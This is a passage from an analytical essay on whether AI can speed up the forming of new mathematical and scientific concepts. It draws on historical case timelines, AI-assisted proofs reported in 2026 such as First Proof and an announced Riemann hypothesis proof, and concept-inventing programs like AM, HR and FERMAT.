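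A theorem prover could not have determined in 1976 which definition of security to adopt. An AI told to attack deterministic encryption would surely have found the trick of encrypting both "yes" and "no" to see which one matches the ciphertext, but somebody would still have had to conclude that the definition, not only the scheme, needed changing.

### Where the years went

The dates in the table are rough. For encryption, the table uses the arrival of public keys as the point when perfect secrecy stopped being a usable standard, although public keys were also a new concept with their own history.

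| Problem | Step | Dates | Years | What more proving or computing would have shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quintic | Noticing | 1545–1771 | 226 | Some of it, since failed searches would have piled up faster |
| | Proposing | 1771–1799 | 28 | Some of it, once somebody thought of closed sets |
| | Testing | 1799–1824 | 25 | Nearly all |
| | Uptake | 1824–1870 | 46 | Filling in Galois's proofs, but not seeing why groups mattered |
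| Gravity | Noticing | 1905–1907 | 2 | Little |
| | Proposing | 1907–1912 | 5 | Little |
| | Testing | 1912–1915 | 3 | The mistake about weak fields |
| | Uptake | 1915–1919 | 4 | Nothing, since it waited for an eclipse |
| Encryption | Noticing | 1949–1976 | 27 | Little |
| | Proposing | 1976–1982 | 6 | The search for schemes and for attacks on them |
| | Testing | 1982 | under 1 | Nothing to save |
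| | Uptake | 1982–1994 | 12 | The search for efficient schemes |

Removing the testing step entirely would have shortened the history of the quintic from 325 years to 300 (a 1.1-fold speed-up), gravity from 14 to 11 (1.3-fold), and encryption not at all. The speed-up for Euler's polyhedra would have been slightly larger, because the missing counterexample took 54 years to appear. Help with testing alone would therefore have done little, and AI would have to shorten noticing, proposing or uptake to make a large difference.

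The dates also suggest that inventing the concept is not always the slow part. For the quintic and for encryption, noticing that the problem needed restating took longer than proposing the new concept, and Cayley's definition of a group went unused for 24 years after he wrote it.

### The objection from hindsight

All three cases are famous because a new question worked, so they cannot show how often one is needed. Many problems are solved in their original form, including the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack equal spheres, which Thomas Hales proved with a computer's help. New questions also often fail to produce a solution. *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) calls Einstein's way of finding general relativity "uniquely successful", but he spent much of his last three decades on a unified theory without success.

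People at the time also could not tell which problems needed a new question. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on it. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune near where he predicted. He later explained Mercury's motion the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan does not exist. An AI that noticed anomalies in 1860 would have found two similar ones and had no good reason to treat them differently.

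This is a strong objection to using the cases to estimate how much of science needs new concepts. It matters less for the comparison between steps, which concerns only what happened when a new question was needed. Hindsight still affects the dates in that comparison. Lagrange's doubt counts as noticing because he turned out to be right, and MacTutor warns against reading the group concept back into work that only contains examples of groups.

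Another objection is that these cases are weak evidence about what large numbers of cheap AI systems could do. The table counts calendar years, and in most of those years few people were working on the problem. Lagrange stopped because he ran out of time, and almost nobody read Ruffini. An AI system could have continued Lagrange's search and read Ruffini's book the day it was published.

If each person working on a problem had a 1 in 200 chance of finding the right idea in any year, ten people would need about 20 years on average, and 1,000 would need about ten weeks. Near-simultaneous discoveries suggest the chance is often not tiny. For example, besides Ellis at GCHQ, a Berkeley student named Ralph Merkle found a way for strangers to agree on a secret in 1974, two years before Diffie and Hellman published theirs.

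The calculation assumes that the minds are independent. Generations of mathematicians believed that a formula for the quintic existed, and adding more people with the same belief would have produced more failed formulas. A thousand copies of one model were trained on the same texts and may share the same blind spots, so their chances of success are not independent either. But a user can tell some copies to assume that the accepted question is wrong. Few people in 1750 would have risked their careers on that assumption, a risk that a model doesn't face. There is no historical example of this approach, so we can't tell from history whether it would produce good ideas or only many bad ones.

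### What would settle the point

Researchers can test AI systems on text from before a discovery, but they already know which question turned out to be right. A stronger test would use problems whose outcome nobody knows. Researchers could list, say, 40 open problems in several fields and record in advance which ones experts suspect are badly posed. They would randomly assign half of the teams working on these problems large AI budgets and the other half ordinary tools. For each problem, they would log when somebody first objected to the formulation, when somebody proposed a replacement, when a test supported the replacement, and when people outside the team began to use it.

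The three views predict different results. If AI mainly helps indirectly, testing should become much faster and the other steps should change little, except where faster testing leads to earlier doubts. If concept formation is a search, proposing should also speed up, especially for teams that run more copies of the AI. If the sceptics are right, the teams with AI should settle the well-posed problems sooner but have no advantage on the badly posed ones. Uptake would take years to measure, but within two or three years the log could be used to check whether the first good objection to a question comes sooner with AI.

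## Who supplied the ideas in the mathematical proofs of 2026

A log like that would take years to fill, but AI systems have already produced hundreds of proofs, and one can ask where the ideas in each came from. Four things matter: who chose the question, who chose the setting (the objects and the branch of mathematics in which the solver works), whether the proof introduced a new object or definition, and whether people can read it.

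Announcements often leave these points unclear. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, repeats Tao's complaints that people announce successes but not failures, and that mathematicians may have steered the models to an unknown degree. The First Proof project avoids both problems by choosing the questions in advance and running the tests itself.

### Ten unpublished problems

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's June round. Mathematicians contributed ten questions from their own research, each with an unpublished proof of at most eight pages. They wrote down in advance what was new in their proof and how hard it had been to find. The organisers dropped two other candidates after trying them on AI models, because the answers followed quickly from published results.

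Four systems then had 24 hours to answer all ten problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were programs built by academic teams that call public models many times. Thirty experts graded the 39 answers without knowing which system had written each one. Seven problems received at least one passing answer, meaning one with at most minor errors. The best single system solved six or seven, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

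The most original answer was to Problem 5, which asks whether a certain kind of string can have more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. The string's two ends are fixed at height zero. It smooths itself out, random noise shakes it everywhere, and it gets a push at any point where its height is exactly zero. A push concentrated at one height is too irregular for the usual methods. The contributors needed four to five weeks and a team in which some people knew one half of the argument and some knew the other. One AI system took a different route, which impressed the referees, and proved that there is at most one pattern.

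The answers to Problem 2 were much less original. If you give a strip of paper half a twist and glue its ends together, you get a Möbius band, but only if the strip is long enough. Richard Schwartz proved that the length must exceed √3 (about 1.73) times the width, settling a conjecture from 1977. For First Proof he posed a variant in which the band consists of flat triangles that stretch in certain ways, so that systems could not simply quote his theorem. He expected a good graduate student who knew his proof to solve it fairly quickly, and wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a solution that did not resemble his own. Three systems solved the problem, all by translating his earlier proof. Several answers reused his terminology and labels without citing him.

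No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, from Larry Guth. Suppose a map takes one four-dimensional box onto another, boundary to boundary, without enlarging any two-dimensional area. Guth claims that if the first box is much thinner than the second in its thinnest direction, the first box must be large in one of two other ways. His new idea was to study what the map does outside a chosen rectangle, where there is more structure to work with. He estimated that he spent about two weeks on the result, using a third of his working time. So a person with the right idea can quickly solve a problem on which every system fails.

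Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the best system, examined the problems it had missed. According to *最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature, he found in a preliminary analysis that the models sometimes missed one key idea in the human proof and sometimes had the right approach but could not complete the details. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, doubted that the unsolved problems were harder, and thought they were further from anything in the published literature. Both remarks support the sceptics' view that models depend on closely related published work, although the answer to Problem 5 shows that they do not depend on it entirely.

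First Proof provides little evidence about concept formation because the contributors supplied the definitions along with the questions. Problem 7, for example, concerns a space built from ways of pairing up the letters of a word. Its contributor, Sucharit Sarkar, wrote that the novelty lay in the definition of this space, and that its properties are fairly easy to deduce once one understands the definition. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding the right conjectures, definitions and frameworks at least as important as proving, but wrote that they had no "concrete proposals" for an experiment to measure it.

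The third round, in October, had the same limit. First Proof (2026) tested five systems on ten new problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages, and penalised wrong answers so that systems would leave a question blank when unsure. Every problem was solved by at least one system. *ProofCouncil*, the program from Schmitt's team, solved nine, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, at a total cost of $36. The other three solved four, three and none, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which also warns against pooling the two rounds because both the problems and the scoring changed. The writing improved less than the proofs. Even *ProofCouncil* received negative average scores on a third of its answers, mostly because of how they were explained.

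### Points one unit apart

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The unit distance conjecture was his answer, and an OpenAI model disproved it in May.

A square grid is a good start. In a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, about 2.0 million pairs are one step apart, but about 7.9 million pairs are √65 steps apart. This is because 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so each point away from the edge has 16 others at that distance. Shrinking the grid so that √65 steps equal one unit gives 7.9 million unit distances.

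Other distances give most points even more neighbours. In a large enough grid, most points have 8 others at distance √5, 16 at distance √65 and 32 at distance √1,105. The numbers under the square roots are 5, 5 × 13 and 5 × 13 × 17. The pattern can be explained using the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers and *i*² = −1. Among these numbers, 5 is no longer prime, since 5 = (1 + 2*i*)(1 − 2*i*). Every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 factors in this way, and each new prime of this kind in the product doubles the number of neighbours.

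The number of neighbours still grows slowly compared with the size of grid required. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. He thought the number of pairs must eventually fall below any fixed power of *n* above the first, such as *n*^1.01. The model found arrangements that stay above one such power however large *n* becomes. It replaced the numbers *a* + *bi* with richer systems from algebraic number theory, which give each point many more neighbours.

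The model chose the setting for Erdős's question, though Bloom considered the step a natural generalisation of Erdős's own. The proof contains a new family of examples, but they are built from number systems that algebraists had already defined. People can read the proof, and Shankar praised its write-up. This favours the view that AI can combine distant fields better than the specialists had. It is weaker evidence that AI can form new concepts, though it would become better evidence if the construction helped with other problems, as Hannah Cairo's method did.

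It is clearer who contributed what to the Erdős problem whose short proof bypassed the usual probabilistic approach. The problem concerns sets in which no number divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve it. It is number 1196 in the Erdős collection. The model worked in the question's original language, but Tao observed that its solution contained an implicit link between numbers and probability. The mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman compared this to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Price's background makes it unlikely that the idea came from him, but Tao, not the model, pointed out the link.

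### The Riemann hypothesis

There are 78,498 primes below one million. A formula that uses only logarithms predicts about 78,628, which is 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the range, here 1,000.

Riemann showed that the error is a sum of waves, one for each zero of what is now called the zeta function. Each zero is a complex number, and a zero with real part β gives a wave that grows like *x*^β. The hypothesis is that β is ½ for every zero that matters here. A single zero with β = 0.6 would eventually produce errors far larger than the square root of *x*.

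**An older proof of a similar fact.** Mathematicians had long known how to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis for equations in clock arithmetic. Take *y*² = *x*³ + 1 on a clock with 7 hours, where 7 counts as 0. It has 11 solutions. One would expect about 7, and a theorem guarantees that the count is never off by more than 2√7, or about 5.3. André Weil proved the general theorem in the 1940s. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a more elementary argument for many cases, which runs roughly as follows for a clock with *p* hours:

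1. Build a polynomial that is zero at each of the *N* solutions one wants to count, and make each zero a repeated one. For example, (*x* − 1)³ has a zero at 1 with multiplicity 3.
2. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. If every multiplicity is at least *M*, then *M* × *N* is at most *D*, so *N* is at most *D*/*M*.
3. A higher multiplicity gives a sharper bound, but the construction works only up to a multiplicity of about √*p*. At that point the error in the count is at most a fixed multiple of √*p*.

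Mathematicians can check the multiplicity of a root by taking derivatives. For example, the polynomial (*x* − 1)³ and its first two derivatives are all zero at 1. Whole numbers have no derivatives, which is a serious obstacle to using the same argument for ordinary primes.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes much of the announcement, including a timeline that runs from 6 October to 16 November. The timeline starts with an argument from OpenAI's 6 October release, which Alpöge recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity.

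Alpöge writes that he had the two of them combining two ideas from a simpler "toy setting", and that he guided the work to "the right situation analogous to that toy setting". After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe". They were looking for a replacement for multiplicity and examined chains of theta lifts.

The name comes from theta series such as 1 + 2*q* + 2*q*⁴ + 2*q*⁹ + …, whose exponents are the squares. In the square of this series, the coefficient of *q*⁶⁵ is 16, the number of neighbours in the grid above. A theta lift uses functions of this kind to turn a highly symmetric function in one setting into one in another setting, while keeping track of arithmetic information. Number theorists had used such lifts for decades. A chain is a sequence of lifts, and in the proof each lift substitutes for extra multiplicity.

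For a sum over the primes up to *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* lifts, which is a thousand lifts for the primes up to one million. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and then added, "what else could it be?" Stepanov's method also needs a multiplicity of about the square root, which explains the second remark, and Claude took the analogy literally at a point where doing so looked absurd.

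**How the proof works.** *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the Lean files, divides the argument into three parts:

1. The long chains, together with other tools from number theory, give an upper limit on a weighted count of primes. The limit holds at every point of a long stretch of numbers, such as 10,000 to 1,000,000, and there are such stretches as far out as one likes.
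2. A zero with β above ½ would produce a wave that eventually breaks through this ceiling, so there is none.
3. The zeros come in mirror pairs, β and 1 − β. Since none lies above ½, none lies below it either.

The guide describes the last two parts as well understood, so whatever is new in the proof lies mainly in the first.

Riemann posed the question, and Alpöge chose to work on it. The setting came partly from an AI result that OpenAI had released, partly from Alpöge's own sense of the right analogy, and partly from Claude. The proof is hard to count as evidence for either side, because no AI system chose the setting alone, but Alpöge also writes that he has little mastery of the area in which Claude finished the argument.

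Alpöge's account needs some caution because he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude also wrote the timeline, and he warns that the parts on which Claude was the expert might not make sense. Still, he had little reason to understate his own part in solving a problem he had dreamed of since childhood, so his statement that Claude far outpaced him near the end is probably sincere.

The chain of lifts is the best candidate for a new concept. Theta lifts are old, but later work could build on a very long chain of them that does the job of multiplicity. The method also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about a large family of related functions. By Asvin G.'s measure, that makes it more than a trick, though the problems are so closely related that this is only a modest start. If mathematicians use such chains for something quite different, the sceptics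 will have to give up their claim that AI only solves problems with concepts people already had.

**Readability of the proof.** The Lean proof has 17 million lines in 175,187 files and is accepted as correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports compiling all the files and running them through two independent checking programs without errors. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later said that his figure of 250,000 pages for the written version was a joke. The actual length is about 60,000 pages, most of which he expects to be unnecessary.

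Explaining the proof has begun but has far to go. On 22 November Rubinstein posted a 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI models, which reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler statements but proves none of them outright. A shortened Lean proof was available by 25 November. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians attended the number theorist Jack Thorne's talk on the proof in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). De Toffoli and Duede's argument that an unreadable proof adds no concept may therefore hold only for a short time.

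Mathematicians disagree about what Alpöge did. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (blogging as Persiflage, 2026) borrows the image of a library that contains every possible book. In his view, Alpöge found a book containing a proof and took it off the shelf, and now everybody can try to read it. After a reader objected, Calegari agreed that the image unintentionally suggested a lack of agency, and wrote that he did not know how to judge the achievement. He also quotes Brian Conrad, who called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari replies that a proof used to come with its author's understanding, but no longer does.

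Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". People who doubt that AI can speed up the forming of new concepts could agree with him, because their doubt is about things that nobody can definitely test.

### What the counts measure

Famous cases may be unrepresentative, so it helps to look at a larger set. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release, which covers 372 open problems. OpenAI reports solving 63% of them in full and special cases of another 27%. The results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models rank highest. Leech and colleagues rate at least three results as "Fields Medal level", after one of the highest prizes in the subject.

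Only 78 of the 372 results in the release (21%) are counterexamples, so AI does not mostly find counterexamples, although Collas, Schneier and Rafi gave them a large place among AI's results in August.

A count of solved problems does not show how often AI fails, so the table also gives the number of problems posed and includes two tests whose problem lists were fixed in advance.

| Problems | Posed to the AI | Solved | Share |
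|---|---|---|---|
| First Proof, third round, best system | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| OpenAI's October release, from Leech and colleagues | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |
| Erdős problems, best model, from Adamczewski and Bloom | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The October figure includes partial solutions, and counting only the problems solved in full lowers it to about 6%. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős problems for interest and difficulty from those still open in August, and each model had a budget of $300 per problem.

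The contributors to First Proof had already found questions with short answers, and the best system answered nearly all of them. On questions that nobody had answered, the success rate was at most a tenth. Part of the difference is due to difficulty, since famous problems are usually ones that people have tried and failed to solve. But part of it probably comes from the work of finding questions that were both new and within reach, and the AI had no part in that work.

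The totals cannot show which of the three views is right, because a list of open problems contains only problems that somebody has stated, usually in a field whose concepts people have refined for decades. An AI that formed an important new concept would add nothing to the totals until the concept helped to solve a listed problem. But the totals are strong evidence that AI can speed up the work around concept formation. In May, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, told Castelvecchi that choosing problems is "more a judgement call" and that people would keep doing it for a while.

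### Finding out who supplied what

Some of these doubts could be settled fairly easily. Anthropic could publish the full exchange between Alpöge and Claude from 6 October to 16 November. It would show who first proposed each step, including the idea of using theta lifts, which Alpöge credits jointly to himself and Claude. OpenAI has published its prompts for only ten of its 372 results, as Leech and colleagues note, and could publish the rest.

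An exchange shows who suggested an idea first, but not whether the other would have found it alone. Finding that out requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see what it contributed. Anthropic could give the October version of Claude only what had been public on 6 October and let many copies work on the hypothesis. Some would get no further help, some would get Alpöge's toy setting, and some would get both the toy setting and the analogy he chose. If only the last group succeeded, his guidance was essential. If copies in the first group also succeeded, the case for AI choosing its own settings would be much stronger. The experiment would be expensive and would require a model that has not seen the proof.

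The Lean files can show whether the proof contains definitions worth keeping. Rubinstein counts 1,484,729 declarations (named items such as definitions and lemmas) on which the final theorems depend. One could list the definitions missing from Mathlib, rank them by how many separate parts of the proof use them, and see which remain in shorter versions. A definition that thousands of lemmas need and that nobody has managed to remove would be a good candidate for a concept that AI formed, though it would still have to prove useful outside the proof.

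First Proof could also adapt its design by having a contributor like Sarkar hold back the new definition, state what it is supposed to achieve, and ask the systems to propose one. Referees who did not know which proposals came from people would then judge each by what it lets mathematicians prove. The results would depend on the referees' taste, and grading would take longer than it does for proofs, but the next round, which tests AI in January 2027, would be a convenient place to try this.

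## Programs built or tested to invent concepts

For fifty years, people have been writing programs to propose definitions. These programs are better evidence than the proofs of 2026 in one respect, because their makers recorded exactly what they put in. Readers can compare the inputs with the outputs and ask how much of the new concept was there from the start.

### AM and HR

In 1976 Douglas Lenat, a doctoral student at Stanford, finished a program called AM. It began with about a hundred simple concepts, such as sets, lists and equality, and stored each one as a short definition in the programming language Lisp. AM altered the definitions, collected examples of the results, scored them for interest and worked next on whatever scored highest. It used 243 hand-written rules of thumb to make these choices, according to *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas,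 Saha and colleagues, 2025).

AM's most famous step took it from equal lists to numbers. Its definition of equal lists went roughly as follows:

1. Two empty lists are equal.
2. Two other lists are equal if their first items are equal and what remains of one list equals what remains of the other.

AM deleted the requirement that the two lists' first items match. Under the new definition, (a, b, c) matches (x, y, z) because removing one item at a time from each list empties them together. Two lists now match exactly when they have the same length, which is close to the idea of counting. AM went on to addition, multiplication and, by looking for numbers with unusually few divisors, the primes.

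In 1984 Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown explained why such a crude method got so far. Lisp grew out of the mathematics of functions, so a few lines of Lisp can express a simple mathematical concept, and a small change to those lines often gives another sensible concept. Lenat had meanwhile written a successor, Eurisko, which altered its own rules of thumb in the same way. Those rules took up long stretches of Lisp, and small changes mostly ruined them. The alterations gave useful rules only after he designed a notation with a separate slot for each part of a rule.

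This diagnosis gives a fairly exact form to the vague complaint that the answer was already in the program. The relevant measures are how many changes turn the starting definition into the concept, and how many useless definitions the same number of changes could produce. AM had to delete only one part of its definition of equal lists to get a definition of equal lengths, and there were only a few parts it could have deleted.

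HR, which Simon Colton developed in Edinburgh in the late 1990s, made new concepts from old ones with fixed production rules rather than by freely altering code. One such rule counts the things that meet a condition. Starting from "*a* divides *b*", the rules can count each number's divisors and keep the numbers with exactly two, which are the primes. They can also keep the numbers divisible by their own count of divisors, such as 9, which has three. HR found these numbers and Colton called them refactorable, though two mathematicians had already defined them in 1990 under another name.

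Primes are central to mathematics and refactorable numbers are a curiosity, but HR's scores for interest were similar for both. Applicability, the share of known cases that fit a definition, is 8 in 20 for primes and 6 in 20 for refactorable numbers when the cases are the numbers from 1 to 20. Comprehensibility, which is 1 divided by the number of construction steps, is also similar because the two concepts take about the same number of steps to build. Productivity, which counts how many later constructions use a concept, would favour the primes, but only after HR had built a good deal on them.

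### FERMAT and learned interestingness

Tsoukalas and colleagues tried to learn the score instead of writing it by hand. Their environment, FERMAT, treats theory formation as a game. The position is everything the program has defined, conjectured or proved so far, and each move adds to it. Nine production rules make definitions and four make conjectures. Another move runs an off-the-shelf prover for up to two seconds to try to settle a conjecture.

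A program that starts with only zero, equality and "add one" can reach the primes like this:

1. Repeat "add one" *n* times, starting from *m*. This gives *m* + *n*.
2. Repeat "add *m*" *n* times, starting from 0. This gives *m* × *n*.
3. Ask whether some *n* makes *m* × *n* equal to *k*. This gives "*m* divides *k*".
4. Count the numbers that divide *k*.
5. Fix that count at 2. This gives "*k* is prime".

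The route is short, but dozens of other moves are possible at every step, so the program needs a measure of interestingness to choose among them. In FERMAT, each measure is a short piece of Python code that computes a number from features such as how many steps it took to make a concept and how many other concepts depend on it.

Tsoukalas and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to find good measures by having it read several that had done well and write new ones. They tried each new measure in one-minute games, and the measure scored a point whenever the program reached an item on a fixed list. For number theory, the list had 180 concepts, theorems and conjectures, mostly from an introductory textbook. Good measures stayed in the pool, and the cycle ran 64 times. In one version, a language model also picked out reusable pieces of the best measures every eight rounds and put them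 in a library for later rounds.

The table shows the average number of items on the list that the program reached per game. The last column is for a field of 27 elements, a small number system with its own list.

| How the program chose what to build on | Starting from zero and "add one" | Starting from ready-made arithmetic | Field of 27 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
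| HR's comprehensibility score | 8.2 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| Best of 64 measures that GPT-4o wrote without feedback | 8.2 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| Evolved measures, no library | 10.2 | 22.4 | 11.3 |
| Evolved measures, with library | 9.6 | 24.0 | 9.8 |
| Items on the list | 180 | 180 | 67 |

Learning the measure helped most when the program started with arithmetic built in, but even then the program reached only about 13% of the list. The library made little difference overall, since the gaps between the last two methods are smaller than the spread between runs. With the library, measures improved faster at first but then stopped improving in two of the three settings. Tsoukalas and colleagues think the model became locked into its own abstractions and stopped writing varied programs.

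In the field of 27 elements, *x* + *x* + *x* is zero for every element *x*. The program defined this operation but never conjectured that the result is always zero. In number theory, primality held the program back because much of the list depends on it. By the time the program found the primes, it had made so many other definitions that it seldom used the primes.

Tsoukalas and colleagues state that the production rules can derive everything on the list from the starting concepts. People chose those rules, and how a system could invent its own remains an open problem. In principle the rules can express much more, because addition, multiplication and "there exists" are enough to encode most of mathematics as statements about whole numbers. But a definition of homology written that way would be so long that no search would find it. The length of a concept's definition under the rules therefore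 matters more than whether the rules can express it.

A second difficulty is that the measures were trained and graded on the same list, so a measure did well if it led to concepts that textbook authors had already chosen. The results show that a program can learn to steer towards known mathematics in a given field, but they are weak evidence that the learned measure would recognise a good concept in a field that has no textbook yet.

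### Homology from tables of numbers

In March 2026 Aggarwal and colleagues set their program the harder task of finding the concept that finally explained Euler's formula for polyhedra. They gave it surfaces made of triangles, mainly spheres and tori (a torus is the surface of a ring, like the picture frame). Two tables describe each surface. The first has a row for every vertex and a column for every edge, with −1 where the edge starts, 1 where it ends and 0 elsewhere. The second records in the same way which edges bound each triangle.

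The program worked with the height, width, rank and nullity of each of these tables, eight numbers in all. The rank is the number of independent columns, and the nullity is the width minus the rank. The two ranks are the *p* and *q* of Poincaré's identity. The numbers for the smallest triangulated sphere and torus are as follows.

| Supplied number | Sphere (a tetrahedron) | Torus |
|---|---|---|
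| Vertices (height of first table) | 4 | 7 |
| Edges (width of first, height of second) | 6 | 21 |
| Triangles (width of second) | 4 | 14 |
| Rank of first table | 3 | 6 |
| Rank of second table | 3 | 13 |
| Nullity of first table | 3 | 15 |
| Nullity of second table | 1 | 1 |

The first nullity minus the second rank gives b₁, the number of independent loops that are not the boundary of any region of the surface. It is 3 − 3 = 0 for the sphere and 15 − 13 = 2 for the torus. The program had to relate V − E + F to b₀, b₁ and b₂ without being told that any of these combinations mattered.

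Two agents, a conjecturer and a sceptic, played against each other. The conjecturer steered a formula-fitting program, which looked for short equations that held for the visible surfaces and joined them into one statement. The sceptic decided which surfaces were visible and how much weight each one had. The system translated every statement into Lean and tried to prove it. If it proved a non-trivial statement, the round ended, and the conjecturer received a large reward and the sceptic an equal penalty. Otherwise the conjecturer tried again, up to 50 times, with a small reward for longer statements. Neither agent received a reward for finding V − E + F or b₁.

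Aggarwal and colleagues then removed one part at a time. The table shows how often the two concepts turned up when the data consisted of spheres and tori.

| Version | Statements with V − E + F | Statements with b₁ | Proven statements with either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitter alone, no learning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full system | 2.5% | 5.7% | 12.7% |
| No reward for provability | 2.4% | 3.2% | 7.0% |
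| No sceptic | 2.4% | 4.6% | 5.9% |
| Random noise added to the proof score | 1.2% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

Only the full system produced a statement that used both V − E + F and b₁. Removing the sceptic or the reward for proofs barely changed how often V − E + F appeared, but roughly halved the share of proven statements that used either concept. The reward for proofs mattered most for b₁, which fits the history of the two concepts.

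Aggarwal and colleagues count four statements as solutions. One amounts to "if b₁ is 0, then V − E + F is not 0". The best, from data that also included surfaces in several pieces, amounts to "if V − E + F equals b₂, then b₀ equals b₁". Both follow from Poincaré's identity. None of the four is the identity itself, possibly because the system discouraged formulas that held for all its data.

The objection that the representation contained the concept is stronger here than for FERMAT. The number b₂ is the second nullity, which the program received as input. "b₁ is 0" means that the first nullity equals the second rank, and this is one of only 28 ways to set two of the eight supplied numbers equal.

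Aggarwal and colleagues reply that such tables are the natural way to present surfaces today, and that the system could learn what the tables mean only from the prover's yes-or-no results. They add that the formula fitter, given the same inputs, never found either concept. They acknowledge that recognizing that such algebra describes shape was a breakthrough, and that their design may not fully control for it.

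The formula fitter's zero probably reflects its objective, and is weak evidence of how hard the concept was to reach. When every surface counts equally, a fitter favors equations that hold for all of them, whereas "b₁ is 0" and "V − E + F is 2" hold only for the spheres, which were half of the data.

Poincaré's larger step was to treat boundaries as things one can add and subtract, and the program began after that step. It picked out a useful combination because that combination made statements provable, which is a small but real piece of concept formation. The choice of surfaces also partly determines what a program can identify. When Aggarwal and colleagues added Klein bottles, which are closed surfaces with no inside, the system identified b₀, b₁ and b₂ far more often. This probably helped because b₂ is 0 for Klein bottles and 1 for spheres and tori, so it varied while the number of pieces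 stayed the same.

### Attempts to have a model reach relativity

The objection is harder to answer for language models than for these programs, because nobody can list what a language model starts from. For example, a model that explains relativity was trained on text about relativity.

One remedy is to disguise the discovery, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues do in *AInstein* by restating well-known discoveries as puzzles without their technical terms. Disguise can remove most of a model's apparent ability. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a model of 20 billion parameters on five cases, asking which of two rival accounts reinterpreted the evidence. Three cases were historical, such as special relativity against Lorentz's ether theory, and two were invented as controls. The model was right 87% of the time when the cases carried their usual names, but 48% of the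 time when every name and symbol was replaced, and guessing would give 50%. It still got the disguised relativity case right all 12 times, because the expression 1/√(1 − *v*²) is recognizable even with different symbols.

The other remedy is to train a model only on text from before the discovery. In February 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it would find general relativity. Several teams have since built models with early cutoffs. These models remain far from a breakthrough like Einstein's, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in Nature.

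Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He gave it observations that physicists could already make, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it Einstein's thought experiment about the accelerating box. The model mostly imitated the language of old physics without connecting the observations, but it once proposed that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.

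It is hard to know how much this answer is worth, because old text could have supplied the phrase. Newton had already thought that light consists of particles, and in the 1890s George Stokes suggested that X-rays are irregular pulses. A modern reader also recognised the good answer among many bad ones, and someone who uses knowledge of quantum theory to make that choice does part of the discovering. For gravity, Hla supplied the thought experiment himself, the step that Zahavy thinks language models cannot take.

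An earlier cutoff leaves more of the work to the model. The training text of Hla's second model, *GPT-1905*, covers Lorentz's theory of the electron and Planck's early work. Lorentz had published the central equations of special relativity by 1904, so a model with this cutoff may only need to reinterpret them, while one with a cutoff of 1900 would also have to find them. Einstein had published the equivalence principle by 1911, the cutoff Hassabis chose, so a model could read it and would only have to find the rest of general relativity. A cutoff of 1906, before the principle was published, would be a much harder test of forming a concept.

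Failure so far is also weak evidence about the limits of the method, because these models are small. Hla's have 3.29 billion parameters. A larger one, talkie, has 13 billion and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. In April 2026 its makers were still working towards a model at the level of GPT-3, which dates from 2020 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026). When they gave their models a few example programs and asked for new ones in Python, a language from 1991, the models managed only one-line programs and small edits. In one success, talkie changed a plus to a minus to turn a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it. A model at this level has little chance of finding general relativity.

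### How later knowledge leaks in

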